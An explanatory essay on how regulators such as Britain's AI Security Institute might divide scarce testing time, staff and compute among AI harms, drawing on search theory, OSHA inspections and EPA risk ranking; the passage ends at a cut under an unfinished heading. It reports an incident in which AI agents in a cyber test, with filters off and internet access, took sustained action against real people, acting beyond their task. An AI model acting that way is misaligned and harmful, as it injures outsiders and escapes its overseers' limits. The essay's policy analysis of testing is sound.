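# How regulators should divide safety testing and compute among competing AI risks

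## What is scarce, and which harms compete for it?

AI safety testing uses experiments to find out what harm an AI model could do or help someone do. Companies test their own models, and since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test them too. These bodies have few specialists, little time before each new model comes out and limited computing power. Each model could cause several kinds of harm, and a testing body cannot spend the same week of work on two harms or two models, so someone has to decide how to divide its resources.

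Most of the testing concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model may write computer code, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. New frontier models appear quickly. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples, and by September of that year the British government's testers had published results for GPT-6 Astra. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, part of which goes on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models and that testers use to examine them. Compute includes specialised chips and the software and infrastructure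 around them.

### What a testing body does with a model

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a convenient example because it has described its methods in some detail. It began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Ten other countries have since set up similar organisations, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The fullest account of a test from start to finish is the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), though some of it describes an ideal that the institute was still working towards.

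The institute does much of its work before the model arrives. It designs its experiments, has senior researchers review them, and drafts the report with the results left blank. It then needs access from the developer. Besides the version the public will use, it wants a "helpful-only" version, which will not refuse dangerous requests, and the ability to switch off the safeguards and give the model some further training. Testers need this access because a refusal is evidence only that a safeguard worked once, and they cannot learn from it what the model could do for someone who had found a way around the safeguard.

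Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. The tests that need the fewest resources are sets of questions that another AI model grades automatically. Agent tests are longer. Testers give the model software tools and a task with many steps, such as breaking into a target computer and finding a hidden "flag". In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model themselves to find out what it can and will do. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies are the most informative about real misuse, but they are slow.

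The institute arranges these methods in tiers. The first tier, automated tests, takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, a second tier of manual work and some expert probing takes another one to two weeks, and a third, with full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks. The testers then compare the scores with those of humans or earlier models and report back to the developer, ideally before release. According to the UK government, testing continues after release and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The tests do not certify that a system is safe, and in 2024 the institute thought the science was too young to give confident assurances of safety.

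### Five inputs, and what money can do about them

Testing capacity is the expert time, model access, test environments and compute that a testing body can use in a given period. For the most urgent work, that period runs from when the developer hands over the model to when it goes on sale, so time is also scarce. Government funding can relieve some of these shortages much faster than others.

Compute is the easiest scarce resource to buy. The price of a test depends largely on its length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that AI models process. Some tests of frontier models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to the AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* (2026). Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one round of nine models on nine sets of agent tasks at about $40,000, and at about $320,000 with eight repeats to see how reliable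 the results are. According to the article, money now limits safety institutes sooner than technique does. That is a real constraint on a small public body, but a government can lift it by approving a payment.

Better methods can also help a body get more testing from the compute it already has. The institute's tool, which stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs in trials on public benchmarks with many short tasks. The institute expects smaller savings when a test has few planned runs, as the long agent tests often do.

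Specialist staff take months to recruit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute's technical staff "its most critical asset" and note that it offers lower salaries than the private sector. Higher pay would presumably help, but hiring would still be slow, and a new biologist can't help build a simulated computer network. The shortage limits testing. Expert red teaming covers a narrower set of topics than automated testing, and the institute's experts usually try each scenario only once.

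Secure test environments became more than an ordinary engineering expense in the summer of 2026. To test a model's hacking ability, evaluators give it computers to attack and must keep it from attacking any others. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a cyber test in which AI agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute ended the tests it was running, as the legal news service Out-Law reported, and paused its highest-risk cyber work. Several of its teams then worked on security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightening controls on internet access, setting up live monitoring and reconsidering how they design the tests. Most testing resumed only around the end of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure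 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The security work took up staff and time, which were the hardest resources for the institute to replace.

Access to the model is hardly for sale. The British institute has no legal power to demand it and depends on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

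Access also comes in degrees. A tester with "black-box" access can only put questions to the model and read its output, while one with "white-box" access can also examine its internal workings and retrain it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also requires the developer's staff to set up safeguards and supervise the testers, and it risks leaking trade secrets. Testers can get access through a law that compels it or by bargaining with the developer, but a larger testing budget alone doesn't secure it.

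Time before release is scarce, and outside evaluators often get only days. Charnock and colleagues note that the British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The institute estimates that its lightest tier takes longer than that from start to final report. Preparing the tests beforehand helps. Starting on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one would also help. The institute has considered this, but nobody has settled how close the resemblance must be.

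Extra compute lets testers run many attempts at once, but a single long attempt, in which the model explores, fails and corrects itself, still has to run from start to finish. Tests are getting longer as models improve, and shorter intervals between releases leave less time to run them.

### The harms

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society. The harms that matter most for dividing up a testing budget are these:

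- Cyberattack. AI systems can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and criminals and state-linked groups already use them. By spring 2026 two models had completed one of the British institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.
- Biological and chemical misuse. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.
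- Loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this. The August incident fell far short of it, since the testers could stop their agents, but it did show agents acting well beyond their task.
- Manipulation, or changing what people believe or do without their full awareness. In experiments AI-written content persuades people at least as well as non-expert humans do. Evidence from outside the laboratory was still thin at the start of 2026.
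- Fraud and related crime, including scams with cloned voices, blackmail and fake intimate images. The cases are well documented, but nobody has good figures on how common they are.
- Discrimination. Bengio and colleagues leave bias out of their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, give it a category of its own and point to automated decisions about hiring, credit and criminal sentencing.

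Fraud and discrimination are diffuse harms. They affect many people, often only modestly, and no single event identifies them. Both depend heavily on how a bank or an employer uses a model, which testers can hardly observe before release. The international report also covers unreliable output, job losses and damage to human autonomy. Testing a single model before release can reveal something about unreliable output but very little about job losses or autonomy.

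Some harms on the list are better documented than others. Fraud has victims who can be counted, while the evidence for biological weapons and loss of control comes largely from laboratory studies, modelling and argument. A testing body would put its effort into fraud if it went by documented cases, but into pathogens if it went by the worst conceivable outcome.

Tests for these harms need different resources. A biology test needs scientists who can judge a laboratory protocol. A cyber test needs simulated networks and a lot of compute. Persuasion research needs human participants, and one experiment that Bengio and colleagues list had 76,977 of them. Moving money from one kind of test to another therefore does not shift testing capacity by the same amount, at least within a year. Competition is sharpest for days with the model before release and for the engineers who connect it to the tests,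 because every test needs both.

### Three different choices

Suppose a developer gives a public testing body ten working days with a new model. The model does better on quick automated biology tests than any earlier model, so the engineers spend the next week preparing it for a panel of biologists. The simulated cyberattack planned for that week starts a week late and is still unfinished when the model goes on sale. The testers have learned a good deal about the model's abilities in biology, but only that it had not completed the cyberattack by the time they stopped, which could mean very little. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes an attack simulation that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens, so a shorter run would have made every model look incapable.

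The decisions made that week divided effort among harms. The British institute generally makes such decisions by concentrating on critical risks with the greatest potential for harm, and it prefers areas where government has special expertise and others are not already doing the work. It has to set these priorities long before any particular model arrives, because only tests that already exist can be run in a ten-day window.

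Testers also have to divide their effort among models. In its first year the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide to which those would be. It acknowledged that this could miss other dangerous systems. A model may also need retesting, since a major update or a new tool can change what it can do. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American models on cyber capability. The finding was useful, but the assessment took testers' time that could have gone to one of those leading models.

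A release decision allows, restricts, delays or refuses access to a particular model. In Britain the developer makes it, and the testers supply evidence. It is only part of the problem, though the visible part, because it involves a named model, a date and a yes or no. Even if the decision to release the model in the example was sound, the body might have prevented more harm by spending its week on the cyber test or on another company's model. The file on this model would not show that.

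The choices also affect one another. If the developer postpones the release by two weeks, the cyber test can finish, but the engineers running it will still be busy when the next company's model arrives, so that model gets a shorter test. Legal theorists call such problems polycentric. A worrying result in biology can also be a reason to restrict one model, re-examine its rivals, or hire more biologists for next year, and evidence that justifies one of these steps may be inadequate for the others.

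## What is the best way to divide a fixed testing budget?

A testing body averts the most expected harm with a fixed budget when the last unit of effort on each risk averts the same amount. If one more day on cyberattacks would avert more harm than the last day on biology did, the body should move a day from biology to cyberattacks, and keep moving days until no further move helps. This is the equal-marginal-value rule, where marginal value means the harm averted by one more unit of testing. It conflicts with giving every risk an equal share, and with putting most of the money on whichever risk could be worst.

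### The rule and a worked example

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the mathematics of dividing a limited search effort to a US Navy research group that needed an efficient way to find enemy submarines during the Second World War. The US Coast Guard's planning software for search and rescue still relies on it. A tester can divide hours among possible harms in the same way that a searcher divides them among patches of sea. The calculation is the same even though a lost ship is in only one place and a model may have several dangerous capabilities or none.

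For each harm, let x be the effort spent on it, a the sensitivity of the tests (how fast they find the danger), and V the chance that the danger is present times the harm averted by finding it. The expected harm averted is then

V(1 − exp(−ax)).

The term exp(−ax) is the chance that the tests still miss a real danger after x units of effort. When a is 0.2, each unit has an 18% chance of finding the danger if earlier units missed it. Returns diminish from the start because a later unit adds nothing if an earlier one has already found the danger. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought this curve fairly realistic for many military searches but saw drawbacks in other uses, and AI tests may well follow a different one. The rule holds as long as each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

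The body wants to maximise the sum of these amounts over all harms without exceeding its budget. The marginal value of effort on one harm is the slope of its curve, Va·exp(−ax). If two funded harms had different slopes, moving a little effort from the lower to the higher would raise the total. So at the best split

Va·exp(−ax) = λ

for every funded harm, where λ is a single number that falls as the budget grows. A harm gets nothing if even its first unit, worth Va, falls short of λ. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains the same thing as a procedure. The planner starts by demanding a very high rate of return, lowers the demand gradually, adds effort wherever the return meets it, and stops when the budget runs out.

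In an example with invented numbers, a body has 10 units of effort to divide between two harms. Harm A has V = 100 and a = 0.2, and harm B has V = 40 and a = 0.5. Effort initially averts harm at the same rate on both, because Va is 20 for each, but testing for B works faster and soon leaves little to find. The slopes are equal when 0.2 times the effort on A equals 0.5 times the effort on B, so A gets two and a half times as much effort, about 7.1 units against 2.9. That split averts 106.4 units of harm, compared with 99.9 for an even split and 86.5 for putting everything on A.

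A third harm, C, has V = 500 and a = 0.008. Its stakes are five times A's, but its tests barely work. The first unit of testing on C averts 500 × 0.008 = 4, while the last unit on A or B averts about 4.8, so C gets nothing. C would get testing only if the budget rose above about 11.3 units.

Better tests would change the best plan. If research doubles a to 0.016, the first unit on C is worth 8, the best plan gives C 3.2 of the 10 units, and the total rises to 112.0. That gain of about 5.5 recurs every time the body tests, whereas diverting one unit from A and B to research loses about 5.2 once. If a single unit of research could double a, the gain would exceed the loss the first time the body used the new tests. Research might take many units or fail, but for a grave harm with poor tests, it often makes more sense to improve the tests than to run them more.

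### Start-up costs and shared tests

A body often has to spend part of its budget on preparation, such as hiring a biologist or building a simulated network, before it can run its first test for a new kind of harm. Suppose that harm B needs 4 units of preparation. Dividing the remaining 6 between A and B by the rule averts 80.6, which is less than the 86.5 from spending all 10 on A. The marginal values are equal at the worse split, so the body has to compare the totals with and without each harm to find the mistake. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, acknowledge the same limit in their model, which assumes diminishing returns although some defences may need a minimum investment before they become cost-effective.

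However, if the body can reuse B's tests on next year's model without paying again, starting work on B averts 187.0 over two years, compared with 172.9 for staying with A. A body that justifies its spending one model at a time would never build B's tests.

Shared tests create the opposite problem, because one test can help reduce several harms. For example, testing whether a model can work unaided on a computer for hours provides evidence about both cyberattack and loss of control. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, studied a similar choice in counter-terrorism, where a government can guard individual sites or spend on border defence and intelligence that protect all of them. The planner should add up what a shared test averts across all the harms it covers. In the example, suppose that a unit of shared work does 60% as much for each of A and B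 as a specialised unit would. It is then worth about 5.8 in total, more than the 4.8 from a specialised unit. But each team would value it at only 2.9, so if the body gives each team a separate budget and lets it choose, neither will fund the shared work.

### Results that would change a decision

The formula counts the harm averted by finding a danger, but finding a danger averts harm only if somebody acts on it. Decision theorists define the value of information as how much the expected outcome improves when people can see a result before deciding. Even a perfectly accurate test has no value of this kind if all its possible results would lead to the same decision.

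In another invented case, a model has a one-in-ten chance of being able to help someone build a weapon. If it can, releasing it without an extra safeguard causes 1,000 units of harm. The safeguard prevents all of that harm, but using it causes a loss of 60 units. With no test, the best decision is to add the safeguard, because a certain loss of 60 is better than an expected harm of 100. A perfect test would let the developer add it only when it is needed, one time in ten. This would reduce the average loss from 60 to 6, so the test is worth 54 units.

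A weaker test that catches 40% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm is worth nothing, because the chance of danger after a clean result is still 6.25%. That means an expected harm of 62.5, so the developer should still add the safeguard. The test begins to have value only when it catches more than about 43% of dangerous models. This complicates the basic rule, because effort spent on the test has no value until it passes that threshold. A small budget spread over many harms could produce many clean results, none strong enough to change anyone's decision.

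The value is also zero if the developer would release the model unprotected whatever the testers found and nobody else would act on the findings. The testers therefore have to judge which findings the developer or others would act on. A finding that fails to delay a release might still lead a government to warn hospitals or banks, and V should include the harm that warning averts.

If a developer will keep its biological safeguards regardless of the next capability test's result, another test of the same capability adds little. Testers would do more good by using the time to try to break the safeguards.

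### Attackers who change route

The basic rule treats each danger as a matter of chance, but a criminal may look for whatever the testers missed. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) finds that the best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the sites where they have the most effect, while the best policy against a deliberate attacker is to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing resources in proportion to risk.

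The example with A and B shows a similar effect. Let V now stand for the harm an attacker could do by each route if nobody found the danger. The best split of 7.1 and 2.9 leaves an expected harm of 24.0 by route A and 9.6 by route B, so an attacker who knows this chooses A. Changing the split to about 8.5 and 1.5 leaves 18.4 by either route. The total across both routes is larger than before, but the most harm the attacker can expect to do falls from 24.0 to 18.4.

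There is good evidence that some attackers do switch. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts…*, cite research showing that terrorists turned from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors. In their own model, a government's best defence depends heavily on what the attacker wants, and it may even be right to leave a target undefended when it could be attacked.

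It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. A gang that wants ransom money won't take up pathogens because a testing body neglected biology, but it might well move from a carefully tested model to a similar untested one, or from one hacking technique to another. Some harms, such as discrimination in hiring, usually have no attacker who could switch. Switching is therefore a better argument for spreading effort across models, and across the methods within a harm, than for spreading it evenly across harms.

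Zhuang and Bier, and separately Powell, studied governments that face both deliberate attacks and natural hazards. Zhuang and Bier found that stronger defences can make an attacker either give up or try harder, and it is hard to predict which. A testing body could reasonably start from the basic rule, then check whether following it leaves an easy route open to someone likely to use it.

### When nobody knows V

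In the example, the best plan gives C nothing when its V is 500, about a third of the budget when V is 1,000, and everything once V reaches about 2,700. An estimate of V for a rare catastrophe could easily be wrong by that much. The rule's answers would then look exact but depend almost entirely on who estimated V.

Search theory has the same weakness. Hong shows that the plan that is best according to the searcher's beliefs can have a lower true chance of success, given where the target really is, than another plan throughout the search. Hong also shows that there is no general method for choosing the plan with the highest true chance at every moment. A long enough search corrects for bad beliefs, since the true chance of success approaches certainty over time, but testers with ten days can't count on that.

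When analysts disagree about where a target is, they often merge their maps into one and compute the best plan for it. Hong proves that combining the best plans for each map can give a higher true chance of success, but not that it always will. A testing body whose advisers cannot agree about V could similarly spend part of the budget according to each view, instead of planning the whole budget around the average of their estimates.

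### Minimum shares, worst cases and reserves

Simpler rules give up some expected benefit to protect against a bad estimate. The table compares four of them with the equal-marginal-value rule, using the same invented harms and a budget of 10 units. The planner believes throughout that C has a V of 500. The last column shows the result if the true value is 5,000.

| Rule | Effort on A, B and C | Harm averted if C's V is 500 | Harm averted if it is 5,000 |
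|---|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal value | 7.1, 2.9, 0 | 106.4 | 106.4 |
| At least 1 unit for each harm | 6.4, 2.6, 1 | 105.3 | 141.1 |
| Equal shares | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 94.3 | 212.7 |
| In proportion to V | 1.6, 0.6, 7.8 | 67.9 | 340.5 |
| Worst case first | 0, 0, 10 | 38.4 | 384.4 |

Here, the minimum share reduces the benefit by about 1% if the planner was right and increases it by a third if the planner was badly wrong. But it would be wasted if one unit were too little to run a working test or to produce a result that anyone would act on. In that case, the minimum for C should go to research on better tests, or to keeping a specialist on staff so that the body can expand quickly.

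Under a worst-case rule, regulators choose the allocation that makes the worst outcome least bad. In the example, the whole budget goes to C, although this reduces the expected harm from C only from 500 to 462 and leaves A and B untested. That is the best choice if the true V is 5,000, but the rule would give the same allocation if V were 500, because it is based on how bad an outcome would be and ignores how well testing works against it.

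In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that large-scale harms from AI deserve more attention. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict beforehand and easy to explain afterwards. According to Kolt, well-documented harms, such as racial bias in tools that predict reoffending, have received significant resources, while risks to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions have received far fewer. People tend to overlook rare disasters, and conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss what they can't quantify. Developers have little reason to fill the gap, because they compete on performance and most of the harm to society doesn't fall on them.

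Kolt therefore wants cost-benefit analysis to put more weight on worst cases. He draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks the worst-case rule is generally a poor guide to policy but is useful when nobody can assign probabilities to the risks. Kolt also rejects prioritising safety at any cost, because restrictions can do harm too, such as by holding back work that would make AI safer. His other principles include using varied regulatory strategies that are unlikely to fail together, and continually trying new ones.

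Whether this should change a testing budget depends on why a harm has been neglected. If officials have in effect set its V to zero because they could not measure it, Kolt's argument applies and the harm should get more of the budget. If they neglected it because the tests are poor, more testing will achieve little, and his case for experimentation is more useful than his case for giving worst cases more weight. The complaint about resources now fits some harms better than others, since the British institute already puts the gravest risks first. The slow erosion of democratic institutions, which Kolt counts among the black swans, is still very hard to examine by testing a model before release.

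A reserve protects against dangers that nobody has listed. If the body in the example holds back 1 of its 10 units, its spending on A and B averts about 5.2 less harm. If a new danger then appears with V = 100 and a = 0.3, spending the reserved unit on it averts 25.9, so the reserve is worthwhile if the chance of such a danger appearing is above about one in five. The actual loss is smaller, because if no new danger appears, the body can still spend the unit on A or B, as long as it does so before the model's release.

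The body needs to hold its reserve in a form it can use quickly. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should prepare for many possible futures instead of relying on a forecast, and point out that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years. This point about delay is important for a body dividing a fixed budget, although their recommendation that governments spend almost without limit on such preparation is little help to it. Reserve money will not produce a virologist within two months, but uncommitted days for engineers and testers, and some spare compute, can be used to test for almost any harm.

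For a regulator that has to decide now, the most defensible plan is probably to divide most of the budget by the basic rule, set aside a small minimum for each grave harm with poor tests, and keep a flexible reserve. The example doesn't show how large the minimums and the reserve should be. It does suggest that modest amounts sacrifice little of the budget's benefit, and that giving the worst imaginable harm first claim on the whole budget sacrifices a great deal if the estimate behind it is wrong.

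### Evidence from workplace inspections

Researchers estimate that better targeting has made a large difference in at least one field. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million workplaces and, together with state agencies, inspects fewer than 1% of them. From 1999 to 2014, one of its programmes listed workplaces with high injury rates, based on figures from two years earlier. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones it would visit.

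That lottery let Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compare the workplaces the software selected with similar ones it passed over. Their sample came from the lists for 2001 to 2010 and included 16,141 cases of a workplace appearing on a list, according to their online appendix. They found that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over the next five years, preventing an average of 2.4. They valued this benefit at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

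The researchers then estimated what the same number of inspections could have done elsewhere. They trained statistical models on half the sample and tested them on the other half, repeating the exercise with 250 different divisions of the data. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

- Choosing the workplaces with the most injuries in their past records would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme.
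- Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many.
- Choosing those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, which is the closest to the equal-marginal-value rule, would have prevented 2.2 times as many.

The simplest of these methods averaged injuries over four years instead of relying on a single year, which might have been unusually bad. It achieved most of the gain without machine learning. A testing body may likewise do well with a rough ranking that avoids obvious mistakes, even if it can't estimate V and a precisely.

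The absolute benefit of an inspection is less certain than the published figure suggests. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the analysis researchers had specified in advance found a 4% reduction in injuries, or 0.8 per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The estimate is conservative because it does not adjust for the 24% of workplaces not chosen for inspection that OSHA inspected anyway within the next three years. The gains from better targeting are also estimates, since OSHA did not try the alternatives.

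OSHA's problem was easier than an AI tester's in several ways. It was dividing inspections among workplaces to prevent one kind of harm, and it had injury counts from before and after each visit. Targeting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries worked almost as well as targeting those where inspections would prevent the most, presumably because inspections had much the same proportional effect in most places. Tests for different AI harms vary far more in how well they work, and with a harm like C, choosing by the size of the danger could be a serious mistake. Johnson and colleagues also found no drop in injuries at uninspected workplaces that faced a higher threat of inspection, whereas some people who misuse AI would probably change their behaviour in response to what testers do.

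A testing body could still copy the lottery. When several models have similar claims to longer testing and there isn't time for all of them, it could choose at random, then record what the extra days uncovered and whether anyone acted on it. After a few years, it would have its own evidence of what another week of testing is worth.

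## How can unlike harms be compared?

Any division of testing effort between two harms implies a comparison of them. Suppose that, on average, one more day of fraud testing would prevent £3 million of theft and one more day of pathogen testing would prevent half a death. Planners who think their current split is right implicitly value a death at about £6 million. If they would rather move a day to pathogens, they value a death at more than that. Even if they refuse to name a figure, their plan implies one, which other people can't easily check.

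Public agencies often make such comparisons by accident. Morgenstern (1987), who directed policy analysis at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* how the EPA set its priorities in the 1980s. Morgenstern found that the priorities were mostly the sum of decisions made inside separate programmes, and that people rarely asked which programme offered the best return. A list of topics can have a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts out of their 2026 edition, partly because other assessments cover such issues. A testing body that used their contents page as its list of harms would give all four a value of zero.

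### Expected deaths or money

The most direct method converts every harm into one unit, usually deaths or money, and multiplies the result by the harm's probability. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that would kill 200 people is an expected loss of two deaths a year. Analysts can add such figures and compare them with the cost of prevention. The conversion is the weak point because a single unit can miss some or all of a harm. A biased hiring tool kills nobody, so a count of deaths leaves it out, and lost wages measure only part of the wrong.

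In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham used this method to estimate how many lives the United States was losing through uneven spending on safety. They collected published figures on the costs and benefits of 185 life-saving measures, from cancer screening to pollution controls, and asked experts how widely each was used. According to Tengs's account, published by the NCPA, a think tank, these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1.23 million years. The difference amounts to about 60,000 lives a year.

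The estimate is so large because the cost of saving a year of life varied enormously among the measures. It was $236 for screening and treating black newborns for sickle-cell disease, and $5.4 million for controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. The 185 measures came from a larger set of 587. For that set, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, 1995) gives a median cost per year of life saved of $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances.

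Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found serious faults in the 1996 estimate. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and EPA had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs said the calculation had treated only 20 measures as wholly unused, so it must have counted at least 59 environmental rules that never took effect as if someone were paying for them. That money could not be moved to save lives elsewhere, because no one was spending it. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some of these controls might be partly in use anyway. Heinzerling thought companies were unlikely to adopt such expensive controls voluntarily.

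The calculation also ignored non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, and it reduced future benefits by 5% for each year of delay. Heinzerling points out that at that rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. Cancer takes years to develop, so the discount made controls on toxic substances look worse.

These faults make the figure of 60,000 unreliable. It was also a poor argument against environmental regulation, because less than 2% of the claimed benefit came from moving money within EPA. Many people still used it that way. The finding that spending was uneven holds up better. The newborn screening was more than 20,000 times as cost-effective as the phosphorus controls, and correcting for discounting or non-fatal illness would be unlikely to close a gap that large.

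### Limits that tighten as severity rises

A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model or develop it further. Other industries state such limits as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

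In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators tolerate different levels of risk for different outcomes, and only very low levels for the most catastrophic ones. Regulators would use these limits to judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The recommendation is modeled on a matrix from civil aviation that sets five levels of probability against five levels of severity and marks some combinations as unacceptable. For AI, severity might range from an event that kills 10 to 100 people to "total human disempowerment".

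The recommendation leaves open how fast the limits should tighten. In this invented scale, every tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100:

| Deaths in one event | Highest permitted chance per year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 100 people and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, while a pathogen release would kill 100,000 and has a 1 in a million chance. The expected loss is 0.5 deaths a year from the cyberattack and 0.1 from the pathogen, so the cyberattack is five times worse by that measure. But the cyberattack's yearly chance is half its limit, while the pathogen's is 100 times its limit, so a regulator using the scale would deal with the pathogen first.

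The ranking changes only because the limits tighten faster than deaths rise. If ten times as many deaths made the permitted probability ten times lower, the scale would rank harms as expected loss does. A regulator who wants the steeper scale therefore needs a reason to think that one disaster with 100,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 disasters with 100 deaths each. Sometimes there are good reasons. A country can rebuild between small disasters, but a very large one might destroy its ability to recover, and people might never regain control of an escaped AI system.

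The steeper scale can favor work that saves fewer lives on average. If testers could cut either risk in the example by a tenth, working on the cyberattack would save an average of 0.05 lives a year, while working on the pathogen would save only 0.01. Limits also don't account for how well the tests work. An analyst can bring a risk under its limit without reducing the actual danger by splitting one scenario into several, so regulators need to define in advance what counts as a single event.

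AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these are levels of capability that trigger particular safeguards, such as tighter security. Capabilities are easier to test for than a probability of harm, but the thresholds often leave out outside conditions that affect the real risk, such as who might attack and how. A model could cross one company's thresholds for both cyber and biology, and a regulator would still not know which was the bigger danger. Capability thresholds work particularly poorly for rights violations, which performance tests may not reveal.

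### Ranking by experts

Experts can also rank harms without converting them into one unit. For EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of the agency's managers and specialists spent roughly nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. Four groups separately assessed cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They did not try to add the four kinds of risk together.

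No problem ranked high on all four lists, according to Morgenstern. Indoor radon ranked high for health and low for ecosystems, while global warming was the reverse. The rankings also differed from EPA's priorities, which were closer to the results of opinion polls. EPA was putting a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites, where the risks ranked medium or low, and little into radon, global warming and damage to the ozone layer.

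The experts had to rely on judgement more than they had expected. They had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants but little or none on hundreds or even thousands of other candidates, so they had to guess whether the 30 were the worst. They also ranked only the risks that remained under existing controls. Industrial water pollution may have ranked low because EPA had worked hard on it, and the risk could have risen again if the agency had cut that work.

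A more basic limitation is that the exercise ignored how easily each risk could be reduced, which the equal-marginal-value rule requires along with the size of the risk. Morgenstern acknowledged this gap but suspected that the first steps against a large, neglected problem are usually very cost-effective. That is a reasonable guess for an AI harm that nobody has tested for, as long as a workable test exists.

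EPA then asked a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers to review the work and, as far as possible, merge the four kinds of risk into two. The committee could not produce a full ranking. Its ecologists sorted problems into high, medium and low risk, and its health experts named only four problem areas where the data firmly supported a high ranking. Its report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), improved on the earlier exercise in one way, by advising the agency to target the greatest opportunities to reduce risk. This is closer to the equal-marginal-value rule than targeting the greatest risks.

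Agencies may find it hard to act on even a good ranking. Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that EPA's powers came from a dozen or so laws with different standards, which left the agency little freedom to set priorities across them. In *Not by Risk Alone*, a 1992 Yale Law Journal article, Shifrin accepted that comparing risks could improve budgets but warned against letting the rankings decide them. Doing so could give the executive branch too much power over the process. It could also push aside scientific uncertainty, the fair distribution of risk and the cost of abandoning work already under way.

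The environmental writer Peter Montague wanted agencies to agree that using fewer toxic substances was desirable and then look for alternatives, instead of relying on quantitative risk assessment. An AI developer could similarly remove dangerous biological material from a model's training data, which might leave less risk to rank. But Ziosi and colleagues say such filtering is difficult and prone to error, and someone would still have to decide which harms to remove first.

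### Asking the public

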